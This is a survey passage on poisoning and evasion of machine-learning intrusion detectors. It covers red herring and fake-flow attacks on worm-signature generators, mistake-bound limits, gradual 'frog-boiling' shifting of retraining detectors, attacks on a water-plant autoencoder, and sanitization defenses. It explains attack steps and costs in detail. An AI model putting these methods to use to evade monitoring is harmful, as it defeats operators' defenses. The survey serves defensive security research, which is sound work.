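The theorem covers only worm flows already in the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that it gives no guarantee for later copies, which are the ones a filter has to stop. Li and colleagues had noted that they could bound the misses among later copies if the captured ones were a random sample of all copies. They didn't derive this bound, and it wouldn't cover a worm that deliberately changes after the signature appears, as in the dropped red herring attack.

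Hamsa resisted the randomized red herring attack better than Polygraph. Newsome and colleagues reported that, with 400 spurious tokens each present in a copy with probability 0.995, Hamsa's signature missed 5% of new copies after 100 samples, compared with 70% for Polygraph's. Polygraph's signature still contains about 242 of the spurious tokens after those samples, while a 5% miss rate corresponds to about ten. Hamsa includes fewer because it stops adding tokens once the signature matches little enough normal traffic.

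Newsome and colleagues didn't explain how they obtained the 5%, and it may make Hamsa look better than it is. In Li and colleagues' design, a final step adds every other token shared by all the flows that the signature matches. That step would bring back all 242 spurious tokens and raise the miss rate back to about 70%.

The dropped red herring attack depends on knowing which spurious tokens Hamsa has used, and Hamsa may choose unpredictably between equally common ones. An attacker who can put fake flows into the suspicious pool can steer the choice by making some tokens more common than others. Newsome and colleagues estimated that n fake flows could force up to n rounds of relearning.

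In their LISABETH paper, Cavallaro and colleagues used fake flows to keep all of the exploit's tokens out of the signature. Hamsa's proof assumes that the noise in the suspicious pool resembles ordinary traffic, and Li and colleagues had conceded that deliberate noise injection could violate this assumption. In the new attack, the worm carries fake tokens that are rare enough to pass Hamsa's limits, and it sends fake flows that contain these tokens but no exploit. If the pool holds ten worm flows and five fakes, each exploit token occurs in 10 of the 15 flows and each fake token in all 15. Hamsa therefore picks a fake token at every step. A few extra flows, the first with one fake token, the second with two and so on, determine the order in which it picks them.

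Cavallaro and colleagues tried this with 20 fake tokens on their own version of Hamsa. Hamsa produced one signature, made entirely of fake tokens, which missed every new copy of the worm. Hamsa also discards flows that match an existing signature, so it could not use the captured worms to correct the mistake later.

LISABETH produces a set of signatures instead of just one. It starts with every token that occurs in a large enough share of the suspicious pool, and turns each one that matches less than a set share of the innocuous pool (1.875% in the tests) into a signature. It combines the remaining tokens into pairs, checks those in the same way, and continues with triples. Under the attack on Hamsa, LISABETH still produces signatures from the fake tokens, but it also produces at least one from exploit tokens alone, which the worm can't drop. In tests with three exploits, it always found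 such a signature, and the average false-positive rate was just under 0.1%.

With enough fake flows, an attacker can push the exploit's tokens below the share of the suspicious pool that LISABETH requires. Cavallaro and colleagues therefore overstated its resistance when they claimed that it withstands every attack on the pool as long as the exploit needs some fixed bytes. LISABETH also produces every signature that passes the test, which helps the allergy attack in which many signatures each block a little normal traffic. The paper's rule against redundant signatures drops a signature if another one matches all the same suspicious flows. Taken literally, the rule would discard the exploit's signature in the example, because the fake tokens occur in the same ten worm flows. The algorithm as printed omits this check.

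### Learning with a limited number of mistakes

In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues had called for generators with provable limits on their errors, and suggested an algorithm called Winnow as a starting point. Nick Littlestone published Winnow in 1988, along with the mistake-bound model of learning. In this model, the learner classifies flows one at a time, finding out the right answer after each and then changing its rule if it wants to. An adversary chooses the flows and their order, and the learner is judged by the total number of mistakes it makes. Unlike PAC learning, the model doesn't assume that flows come from a fixed distribution.

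Winnow suits problems in which only a few of many features matter. To learn a conjunction of tokens, it can treat each missing token as evidence that a flow is harmless. All N tokens start with a weight of 1, and Winnow classifies a flow as harmless if the weights of its missing tokens add up to at least N/2. When it lets a worm through, the tokens that the worm lacked can't be essential, so Winnow sets their weights to zero. When it blocks a harmless flow, at least one of the missing tokens must be essential, so it doubles the weights of all of them. If k tokens are essential, Winnow makes at most

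2k · log₂N + 2

mistakes. With four exploit tokens and 400 spurious ones, that is 71. The Perceptron, an older algorithm that adjusts its weights by addition, does much worse. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997), in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, showed that an adversary can force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to kN.

### What an attacker can force on any generator

Venkataraman and colleagues used the mistake-bound model to ask how many errors an attacker can force on any generator that relies on byte patterns. Their attacker knows which features the generator uses, though not necessarily its exact settings, and can't cause false labels.

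The exploit has n critical tokens, which every copy of the worm needs. The attacker hides each one in what Venkataraman and colleagues call a reflecting set, which contains all the tokens that the generator rates as equally likely to belong in the signature. Red herrings or requests planted in the innocuous pool can supply these look-alikes. Reflecting sets are also larger for a generator that checks only how rare each token is in normal traffic than for one that also checks pairs of tokens. If each set has r members, including the critical token, there are rⁿ possible signatures.

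Venkataraman and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic generator to make at least n·log₂r mistakes, where n is the number of critical tokens and r is the number of candidates for each. For example, suppose one critical token is either aaaa or cccc, and the other is either bbbb or dddd. The attacker sends a flow containing aaaa, bbbb and dddd, which is an attack only if the first critical token is aaaa. The generator is wrong if it blocks the flow and the token is cccc, or if it lets the flow through and the token is aaaa, so the attacker can force a mistake whichever it does. A second flow, containing aaaa, cccc and bbbb, forces another mistake over the second token. With larger sets of candidates, each flow contains half of the remaining candidates from one set and all the candidates from the others, which forces log₂r mistakes per set.

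A real attacker can't choose the critical tokens, because the flaw in the server determines them. But a generator that can't tell the candidates apart can only guess, and will be wrong half the time. Randomized generators therefore make, on average, at least half as many mistakes as the bound for deterministic ones.

The bounds are much higher for a generator that has to avoid one kind of error entirely. The last column of the table is for four critical tokens and 400 spurious ones, so r is 101.

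| Type of generator | Mistakes an attacker can force | n = 4, r = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | n·log₂r | 27 |
| Randomized | ½·n·log₂r on average | 13 |
| Never blocks a harmless flow | n(r − 1) missed worms | 400 |
| Never misses a worm | rⁿ − 1 false alarms | 104 million |

A generator that never blocks a harmless flow has to require every token it hasn't yet ruled out, so the worm can drop the spurious ones one at a time. This is the dropped red herring attack, and the 400 mistakes match the 400 samples Newsome and colleagues calculated. A generator that never misses a worm has to block any flow containing one candidate from each set, and each false alarm rules out only one of the 104 million combinations. Allowing it to miss a single worm reduces the bound to 10,200 false alarms.

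The bound is fairly mild for a generator that can tolerate both kinds of error. In Newsome and colleagues' model of a spreading worm, 27 missed samples would let the worm infect less than 3% of vulnerable hosts, compared with 33% for 400. With 71 misses, the most that Winnow could make, the worm would infect about 7%. However, both the worm model and the mistake-bound model assume that the generator learns from every mistake immediately. A gateway gets this feedback only if something else reveals which of the flows it let through were attacks. Venkataraman and colleagues also assume that the true signature stays the same, so the generator must start again if the worm switches to a new flaw.

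Venkataraman and colleagues found that learning is easier when a signature only has to be right about attacks and about traffic that regularly occurs. The difficulty then depends on the overlap ratio d, the largest share of the critical tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For generators that use weighted sums of tokens, the lower bound on mistakes drops to log₁/d r, the logarithm of r to base 1/d. Two of the three tokens in Hamsa's signature for the ATPhttpd exploit, "GET /" and "HTTP/1.1", occur together in ordinary requests, so d = 2/3. With r = 100, an attacker can then force at least 12 mistakes, compared with 20 under the general bound. A low bound doesn't prove that a good algorithm exists, and they concluded only that pattern extraction "may work" if the overlap is small and few or no labels are wrong.

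A learner can also avoid mistakes by declining to answer. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), the learner keeps a score based on past examples and predicts only when one of the two labels would lower it sharply. Every wrong prediction uses up part of the score, which limits the number of mistakes even in the worst case. A signature generator could similarly send doubtful flows to a slower, more reliable check.

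### Watching the exploited program

The most reliable check available in 2006, used by both TaintCheck and Vigilante, was to run the server and see what a flow did to it. TaintCheck marks all data that arrives from the network and follows it through the server's memory. Vulnerability-based signatures, which David Brumley and colleagues proposed in 2006, describe the inputs that can exploit a flaw, whichever worm sends them.

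Monitoring of this kind keeps fake flows out of the suspicious pool. If the signature also comes from the analysis, red herrings and correlated outliers no longer work, because the analysis ignores bytes that play no part in the exploit. In the ATPhttpd attack, for example, a signature that tested the length of the padded field would match every copy, whatever the padding contained. It would not match ordinary requests, which makes an allergy attack difficult.

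Because such monitoring slows a server, Newsome and colleagues envisaged using it sparingly, to label samples for a learner that produces a faster filter. But that learner would again be open to red herrings. Li and colleagues objected that the monitor has to run the right version of each vulnerable server, and that early in an outbreak a worm is unlikely to reach one of the few monitored machines, whereas most of the traffic passes through a gateway.

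Perdisci and colleagues' objection about worms such as Sasser, which attack the operating system, holds for a monitor that protects only the web server, but it applies less to the approach in general. Minos, a 2004 design that Newsome and colleagues cite, covered the whole machine by building the tracking into the processor, though this required new hardware or slow emulation.

None of these generators seems to have been in wide use by 2008. Newsome and colleagues wrote in 2006 that no automatic worm-signature generator had yet been widely deployed, and Li and colleagues had to make their own test worms because they knew of no polymorphic ones on the internet. Cavallaro and colleagues wrote in 2008 that Polygraph and Hamsa "have been deployed", but they named no site that used either. In an earlier technical report on LISABETH, they said that security experts still wrote all the signatures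 in intrusion detection systems by hand.

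## Gradual poisoning of detectors that keep retraining, from 2006

An attacker has to send suspicious-looking traffic to poison a signature generator, but has to look harmless to poison a self-updating detector, which retrains on the traffic it has accepted as normal. The attacker therefore has to shift the norm in small steps. The developers of NIDES had warned of users who did this, but did not estimate the effort required. In 2006 Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph calculated it for a very simple detector. Later work showed that the effort depends mainly on how much the detector forgets and how much of its data comes from people other than the attacker.

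### Dragging the center

The detector represents each observation, such as a web request, as a point. It computes the mean c of its training points and accepts a new point x if x lies within a fixed radius r of c. PAYL uses a similar test. The detector adds each accepted point to its training data and recomputes c. It discards rejected points.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno and colleagues also described how an attacker can make this detector accept a point A outside the boundary. The attacker draws a line from the center c to A and sends a harmless point located where the line crosses the boundary. This point pulls the center further toward A than any other point the detector would accept. The detector recomputes the center, the boundary moves slightly toward A, and the attacker sends the next point from the new boundary. The attacker repeats this until A is inside the boundary.

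For example, suppose a detector measures only the length of requests, with a center of 500 bytes and a radius of 100. The attack is 1,100 bytes long. The attacker starts with harmless requests of 600 bytes and lengthens them as the limit rises. Once the center reaches 1,000 bytes, the detector accepts the attack. The center has then moved 500 bytes, so the displacement D, measured in radii, is 5.

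The attacker has to know roughly where the center is. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, considered this realistic because someone who can record traffic to the same server can compute nearly the same mean. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) also defended the fixed radius, arguing that operators usually set such a threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and that a learned radius would give attackers something else to poison.

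### A detector that forgets nothing

Suppose the detector starts with n harmless points, keeps every point it accepts, and receives nothing but the attacker's data from then on. The first poisoned point lies one radius from the center, so the mean of the n + 1 points moves r/(n + 1) toward it. The next poisoned point moves the mean r/(n + 2). After i poisoned points the displacement is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n).

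Solving for i gives the cost of the attack:

i ≈ n(e^D − 1).

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 147,000 points to move the center by five radii. The number needed grows exponentially with distance because every old point, including those the attacker sent earlier, reduces how far a new point can move the center.

This is the cost if the detector retrains after every point. Retraining in batches makes the attack more expensive, because all the points in a batch have to lie inside the same old boundary. However many points the attacker sends, one retraining moves the center by less than one radius. Barreno and colleagues derived the trade-off for a detector that has no data before the attack. For one that starts with n points and retrains T times, the same reasoning gives a cost of at least

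n · [(T/(T − D))^T − 1].

In the example, the attacker needs about 168,000 points with 100 retrainings and about a million with ten. A smaller radius also increases the number of points needed, because the attacker must move the center by more radii to cover the same distance, but it causes more false alarms.

### Which old point to discard

A detector that keeps everything becomes slow to follow honest changes too, and following them is the reason for retraining. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyzed a detector with a memory of n points, in which every accepted point replaces an old one. They compared four rules for choosing the old point. Oldest-out removes the point that has been in memory longest, random-out removes one at random, and nearest-out removes the one most similar to the new point. Average-out removes no particular point. It subtracts the current mean instead, so the detector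 only needs to store the center:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

Under average-out, every poisoned point at the boundary moves the center by r/n, no matter how many came before it. After i points the center has moved D = i/n radii, so moving it D radii takes nD points. With n = 1,000, moving the center five radii takes 5,000 points instead of 147,000.

Average-out gradually reduces the weight of old points. With n = 1,000, a point loses half its weight after about 693 new ones. The nightly decay in NIDES had a similar effect, and each user supplied all the data for their own profile, as this calculation assumes.

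Random-out takes the same number of poisoned points on average, since a randomly chosen point lies, on average, at the center. Kloft and Laskov treated oldest-out as essentially equivalent too. The number of poisoned points it takes grows linearly with the displacement, but it is easier to attack than average-out. While the center moves toward A, the oldest points lie behind it, and removing them moves it further forward. The update rule implies that the center eventually moves about two radii for every n poisoned points, so a displacement of five radii takes roughly 2,700 points.

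Under nearest-out, an attacker who keeps sending points from the boundary will mostly replace their own previous point, which was almost in the same place, so the center will barely move. A better attack uses the Voronoi cell of each of the n stored points, which is the region closer to that point than to any other stored point. In each cell, the attacker finds the place furthest toward A that is still inside the boundary and calculates how far a new point there would move the center. The attacker then chooses the point that would move it furthest. Standard optimization software can solve each of these n problems efficiently. The attacker also has to watch for stored points whose cells are about to fall outside the boundary, because no acceptable point could then replace them and they would hold the center back indefinitely.

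Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 random points in 2 to 100 dimensions, sending 500 poisoned points each time. The center moved at a steady rate, so nearest-out does not restore the exponential growth in the number of poisoned points the attacker needs. The rate was low in two dimensions but slightly higher than under average-out in 100. Roughly, if n cells of equal size fill a sphere in d dimensions, each cell's radius is about n^(−1/d) times the sphere's. With 100 points, that is 10% of the sphere's radius in two dimensions and 95% in 100 dimensions. In many dimensions, the attacker can therefore place a new point far from the one it replaces, which moves the center faster.

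### When other people send data too

In all these calculations, the attacker sends everything the detector receives. On a busy server, most requests come from ordinary users, and these requests pull the center back.

Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from ordinary traffic otherwise, and the detector uses average-out. A poisoned point moves the center forward by 1/n radii. Ordinary points lie, on average, at the original center, which is now D radii behind, so an ordinary point moves the center back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is

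[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

It reaches zero when

D = ν/(1 − ν).

With ν = 10%, the center settles about 0.11 radii from where it started, however long the attack lasts. If n = 1,000, it covers most of that distance within the first 5,000 points, of which the attacker sends about 500. To hold the center one radius away, the attacker would need to send half of all traffic, and to hold it five radii away, 83%. The formula is the same as Kearns and Li's for the unavoidable error, with ν in place of β, because both are the ratio of poisoned to honest data.

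The limit applies to the expected displacement, so chance can move the center slightly past it. For n = 1,000 and ν = 10%, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of about 0.025 radii. An attack point just beyond the limit might therefore get through if the attacker keeps trying. A larger memory reduces these fluctuations but also makes the detector slower to adapt.

The derivation also assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary points. But as the center moves, the detector discards those that fall outside the boundary. They no longer pull the center back, and the attacker's share of the remaining data increases. Without intervention, this feedback can keep accelerating the shift. Once the center has moved two radii, the old and new spheres no longer overlap, and the detector rejects everything it used to accept. The displacement of five radii in the earlier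 examples would therefore lock out every ordinary user or trigger alarms for them, which an operator would almost certainly notice.

Kloft and Laskov turned this side effect into a defense. The operator monitors the false-alarm rate, and if it exceeds a cap α, the detector goes back to a safe earlier state and stops updating. As long as the attacker stays under the cap, the detector rejects at most a fraction α of ordinary points. This weakens the backward pull by at most that fraction. The rejected points also lie mostly on the side away from A, so the remaining ones lean toward A, by at most α radii on average. Setting the forward and backward pulls equal gives the new limit:

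D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With ν = 10%, the limit is 0.111 radii if the detector never rejects an ordinary point, 0.117 with a cap of 0.5%, and 0.14 with a cap of 2.5%. A strict cap therefore keeps nearly all of the protection.

To apply the cap, the operator has to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggested holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there was enough to estimate the false-alarm rate before training on it. The cap also lets an attacker who merely wants to cause trouble stop the detector from updating, by deliberately pushing the false-alarm rate over the limit.

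### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and on 69 attacks of 20 kinds, which they generated with Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. They edited the attacks to match ordinary requests in everything except the malicious content. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, out of about 16.8 million possible. Only about 250 directions accounted for 99% of the variance in the data, but that is still enough for the attack on nearest-out to work well.

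A point chosen by geometry may not match any request that can actually be sent, so Kloft and Laskov approximated each point by joining pieces of ordinary requests in the right proportions. They suggested putting the result in a GET request's body, which web servers are supposed to ignore. However, such requests are long and therefore conspicuous.

In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all traffic to a nearest-out detector with a memory of 250 requests and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The center moved about half as fast as the theory predicts for average-out, probably because of the approximations. The attacker never needed more than about 88 poisoned requests, or 35% of the number the detector's memory holds.

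So few were enough because the attacks lay just outside the boundary. The table shows three of them, with two hypothetical targets for comparison. The distances and traffic shares for the three attacks come from Kloft and Laskov's measurements and calculations. The other figures come from the formulas above, assuming that n = 1,000 and, for the traffic shares, that no ordinary requests are rejected.

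| Target | Distance outside the boundary, in radii | Poisoned points if the detector keeps everything | Poisoned points under average-out | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 60 | 58 | 5.5% |
| PHP include | 0.097 | 102 | 97 | 8.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit | 0.179 | 196 | 179 | 15.2% |
| Hypothetical | 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Hypothetical | 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

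Against the real attacks, a detector that never forgets is hardly more secure than one that forgets. The exponential growth in the attacker's effort matters only over long distances, and an attacker who can disguise an exploit doesn't have to go that far. The attacker's need for a large share of the traffic protects the detector much better. In the full set of 20 attacks, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

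Kloft and Laskov checked the calculated share for the WebDAV exploit by simulating an attack on an average-out detector. The predicted share was 15.2%, and the attack failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. In a separate test, they measured how much false alarms rose during such attacks and concluded that a 0.5% cap on the false alarm rate would seldom disturb the operator. But they estimated the rate on only 500 requests, so the difference between the normal 0.1% and the cap was about two requests.

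How hard it is for an attacker to supply 15% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argued that it would take exorbitant resources on highly visible sites. But if a small site receives 10,000 ordinary requests a day, an attacker can reach a 16% share by sending one request every 45 seconds. If the detector's memory holds 1,000 requests, the expected displacement would be large enough to let the WebDAV exploit through in under seven hours.

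The simulation also drew its ordinary traffic from one small collection, and the theory assumes that the average ordinary request never changes, although detectors retrain because it does. The attacker needs a smaller share of the traffic if ordinary requests drift toward the attack, and a larger share if they drift away. An operator can also filter new data before retraining, which makes it harder for an attacker to contribute any.

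### Boiling the frog

*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2009), by Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, gave this kind of attack its popular name, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating up. The target was a network coordinate system, which gives each computer a position in an imaginary space so that the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between the two computers. A program can then find nearby partners without contacting every candidate. Vuze, a popular program for the file-sharing network BitTorrent, used such a system.

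The computers work out their positions from measurements and from the positions that others report, so a participant can distort the map by lying. In 2007 two research groups showed that simple lies could disrupt several well-known systems, and proposed filters that ignored reports too far outside the usual range. A frog-boiling attacker tells only small lies, each within that range, that add up over time. If a filter rejects changes of more than 5 milliseconds, an attacker who shifts their reported position by 1 millisecond at each update can move it 200 milliseconds in 200 updates without triggering the filter. In a variant, several groups of attackers move in opposite directions and pull the network apart.

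Like the detector with a limited memory, the filters fail because they learn what is normal from recent behavior, which comes to include the small lies. Honest computers in a coordinate system may also resist the attack less than ordinary web traffic does in Kloft and Laskov's model, because they adjust their own positions to fit what the attackers report. Ordinary web users keep sending the same kinds of requests wherever the center is. Other researchers later tried to detect the attack with classifiers trained on examples of it. From 2009, the same gradual approach also appeared in attacks on monitors of backbone traffic.

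### Neural networks that watch a water plant

The detectors so far are simple enough that an attacker can calculate the best attack, but attacking a neural network requires a search. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) searched for attacks on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

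Their detector monitors an industrial plant and retrains regularly on new sensor readings that have not raised an alarm. The attacker controls a sensor and wants to report, for example, that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the plant keeps filling it until it overflows. The false readings go to both the detector and the controller that runs the pumps. The attacker also knows everything about the detector's neural network, including its weights and when it will retrain.

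Kravchik and Shabtai proposed two ways to find the poison. The simpler one starts from a harmless signal and tries a signal halfway between that and the attack. If the new signal raises an alarm, the algorithm tries a smaller step. If not, it adds the signal to the training data, retrains the network and continues from there. It stops when the attack no longer raises an alarm or the steps become negligibly small. If the poisoned network starts raising alarms on normal data, the algorithm adds clean signals until the alarms stop.

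The other method, back-gradient optimization, calculates how a small change to the poison would affect the network's error on the attack after retraining. The poison affects this error only through the weights, so the algorithm undoes the training one step at a time and records how the poison influenced the weights at each step. It then changes the poison in the direction that reduces the error most.

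The results on artificial signals were mixed. The signal was a sine wave between −1 and 1 with some noise, and the detector raised an alarm when its reconstruction was off by more than 0.2. For long signals that the network processed whole, the simpler method could hide attacks that changed the wave by up to 0.4, and the amount of poison needed grew linearly with the size of the change. The limit may be 0.4 because the network reconstructs both the normal and the attacked signal as a wave halfway between them, which is within 0.2 of each only if they are at most 0.4 apart. The requirement that normal data raise no alarms would then limit the attacker much as Kloft and Laskov's cap does.

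The real data came from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The dataset contains 51 sensor and actuator values, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Ten of these attacks used false sensor readings and suited the experiment. In two of them, the reported water level changed by only one millimeter per second. The detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks.

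Kravchik and Shabtai's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that neural detectors for physical processes are more robust to poisoning than malware or image classifiers. They tested one small type of network on ten attacks, and two algorithms' failure to find effective poison doesn't prove that none exists. They also had no access to the plant and didn't know what the sensors would have shown without the attacks, so they had to build the poison from the recorded attacks. Such detectors could still plausibly be hard to poison, because they usually read the data in overlapping stretches. Each false value therefore has to fit several stretches, and the false signal has to be much longer than the attack it prepares for.

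Two years later, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), a larger team that included both of them, were less optimistic about the defense. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, they reported that the same two methods were effective. They extended the tests to more real-world datasets, other network designs and the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. They also gave a reason operators can't simply stop retraining. In earlier work on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, the process had changed so much that a detector trained on the old data was useless on the new.

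In the simulated plant, unlike in recorded data, the controller responds to a falsified sensor reading by opening a valve or starting a pump, and other sensors register the effect. This response can expose the poison or weaken it. Kravchik and colleagues expected it to matter a great deal. If they were right, tests on recorded data alone make poisoning look easier than it would be in a running plant.

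## Cleaning training data and letting models vote, 2008 to 2011

Kloft and Laskov's safeguard against gradual poisoning stopped a detector from updating once it raised too many false alarms. Other researchers tried to remove the poison before the detector trained on the data, an approach known as sanitization. This is difficult because the traffic is unlabeled, and finding the attacks in it is the same task the detector is being trained to do.

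### Models trained on slices of time

In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues based their method on the assumption that any particular attack would appear in only a small part of several weeks' traffic. A worm usually hits a server for a short period and then fades as administrators patch or filter the infected machines, while ordinary requests keep coming. They acknowledged that the assumption may not hold during a flood of packets or an outbreak like Slammer. They had tried the idea on a smaller scale in *Data Sanitization* (2007).

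The method cuts the training traffic into N slices of a few hours each and trains a separate copy of the anomaly detector, called a micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then judges every packet in the traffic that needs cleaning, which may be the same traffic or a later batch. Let Lᵢ be 1 if micro-model i considers a packet abnormal and 0 otherwise. The packet's score is

score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N),

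where the weights w are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. If the score exceeds a threshold V, the method removes the packet. The detector trains its final model on the remaining packets and a second, "abnormal" model on the ones removed.

Suppose there are 25 slices with equal weights, V is 0.35, and a micro-model accepts an attack only if its own slice contained it. If the attack occurs in 2 slices, the other 23 models reject it. Its score of 0.92 is above V, so the method removes every copy, including those in the two poisoned slices. If the attack occurs in 20 slices, only five models reject it, its score is 0.20, and it stays in the training data. Sanitization works as long as the share of poisoned micro-models is below 1 − V, or at most 16 of the 25 in this example.

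With a V of 0.15, the method would remove even the attack that occurs in 20 slices. But it would also remove any harmless request that four of the 25 models didn't recognize, and the final model could then raise false alarms over such requests.

### A detector that learns from a single packet

Cretu and colleagues tested the method on PAYL, which models the frequencies of single bytes, and on Anagram, a newer detector introduced by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006). Anagram uses n-grams, overlapping sequences of n bytes. With n = 5, the text "GET /index" contains "GET /", "ET /i", "T /in" and so on. A packet's score is the share of its n-grams that never occurred in the training data.

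Anagram records only whether a five-byte sequence has occurred, not how often, because the roughly 1.1 trillion possible sequences are far too many for reliable frequency estimates. In 90 hours of traffic to a university department's web servers, a third of the distinct five-byte sequences occurred only once. In one test, Anagram detected every attack with a false-positive rate of 0.006%, compared with 0.089% for a version that counted frequencies.

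Anagram stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions turn each sequence into positions in the row, and Anagram sets the bits there to 1. If all the bits for a sequence are already 1, it treats the sequence as known. Different sequences can share bits, so it occasionally mistakes a new sequence for a known one, but never the reverse. The filter needs only a few bits per sequence and doesn't store the traffic itself.

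This design makes Anagram easy to poison. After training on an attack packet once, Anagram has learned every sequence in it, and the same packet will score zero from then on. A single odd packet usually changes PAYL little, because PAYL averages over many packets.

### Results on departmental traffic

Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic to three hosts in Columbia University's computer science department, about four million packets with content. The traffic included real attacks on phpBB, a program for web forums. They trained 100 micro-models on the first 300 hours, each on three hours of traffic, then built the final model from the next 100 hours and tested it on the last 100. The table gives the average rates before and after sanitization.

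| Detector and host | Detection before | Detection after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| PAYL, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| PAYL, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| PAYL, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

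Anagram had learned the forum attacks as normal and missed all of them until sanitization removed them from the training data. Adding patterns of known attacks from Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, raised its detection rate to only 17% to 20%. PAYL still missed some attacks after sanitization because their byte frequencies resembled those of ordinary requests. Its false positives on the lists host fell steeply because sanitization removed the 161-byte packets, and PAYL's model for that length had caused most of the false positives. PAYL then used its model for 178-byte packets instead.

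Average detection across the six rows rises from 17% to 87%, which fits the paper's claim of a fivefold improvement. But the researchers chose the value of V that gave the best detection, and an operator without labeled attacks couldn't do that. The poison was also probably accidental, since it came from attackers who were trying to break into forums and had no evident interest in the detector.

### Sending the alarms to a slower server

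Even after sanitization, most alarms were false. A false-positive rate of 0.10% on www1 meant about 775 false alarms in 100 hours, compared with 99 attack packets. PAYL raised about 51,000 false alarms on the same host while detecting 76 attack packets.

Cretu and colleagues proposed sending suspicious packets to a shadow server instead of a human operator. This is a second copy of the server software, with instrumentation that checks whether a packet takes it over. If the detector wrongly diverts a fraction f of the traffic and the shadow server is s times slower than the real one, the average delay grows by a factor of

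(1 − f) + s·f.

With s = 44, the slowdown reported for one such system, the factor is 1.04 for Anagram on www1 and 3.9 for PAYL. These are estimates, not measurements of a combined system, but they show that a detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are real, if checking them adds little delay overall. An attacker could increase that delay by sending many odd but harmless requests.

The shadow server also has to stay in the same state as the real one, which is often difficult, and it recognizes only the types of attack it is instrumented to detect. It doesn't help against successful poisoning, because a poisoned model accepts the attack and never sends it to the shadow server.

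### Attacks that last, and help from other sites

To test a persistent attack, Cretu and colleagues put one of the forum attacks into every slice and into the traffic for the final model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host.

A persistent attack that kept changing was much less effective. The researchers used CLET, the program for making code polymorphic, to generate 2,100 samples of attack code. They put 20 into each of 100 slices and the remaining 100 into the traffic for the final model. Every micro-model rejected all of the final 100, because on average 82% of each sample's n-grams were new to it. A poisoner therefore has to keep sending nearly the same bytes.

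Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites share their abnormal models to deal with persistent attacks. A normal model is of little use elsewhere because each site has its own pages and programs, but an attack looks similar everywhere. If an attack lasts for weeks at one site and only hours at another, the second site will remove it from its own training data and include it in its abnormal model. The first site can then use that model to find the attack in its own data.

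Anagram can clean its normal model directly by deleting every n-gram that the model shares with another site's abnormal model. A slower method is to remove the training packets that resemble any of the other sites' abnormal models and then retrain. Both methods restored full detection when the researchers poisoned each of the three hosts in turn with each of four forum attacks, leaving the other two hosts clean.

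| Average on www1 | Detection | False positives | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 44.9% | 0.10% | – |
| Shared n-grams deleted | 100% | 0.24% | 14 seconds |
| Packets checked, model retrained | 100% | 0.10% | 33 minutes |

The direct method was faster but deleted about 65,000 n-grams on www1, many of them apparently harmless, whereas retraining removed only 231.

The test assumed that another host had seen the attack and removed it. An attack aimed at only one site wouldn't be in anyone else's abnormal model, so sharing wouldn't expose it. A malicious participant could also put another site's ordinary content into an abnormal model, causing that site to raise false alarms about its own traffic, much as in an allergy attack. Cretu and colleagues recognized the risk from malicious participants but left it to future work.

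### Setting the slices and the threshold automatically

Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues automated the choice of slice length and V in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009). Their program ends a slice once new n-grams are arriving at a low, steady rate. Slices lasted about 2 hours and 20 minutes on average on both hosts they tested.

To set V, the program uses only the packets that at least one micro-model rejects. Let p(V) be the share of these packets that the vote would keep at threshold V. The program chooses the V with the largest p(V) − V, to keep most of the disputed packets while staying as strict as possible. If no value is clearly best, the vote can't separate normal from abnormal traffic, and the operator should be told.

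The program chose 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists. With these settings, Anagram detected 93% of attack packets on www1, with 0.16% false positives. The best settings found by hand detected 100%, with 0.10% false positives. On lists, the automatic and manual settings gave identical results.

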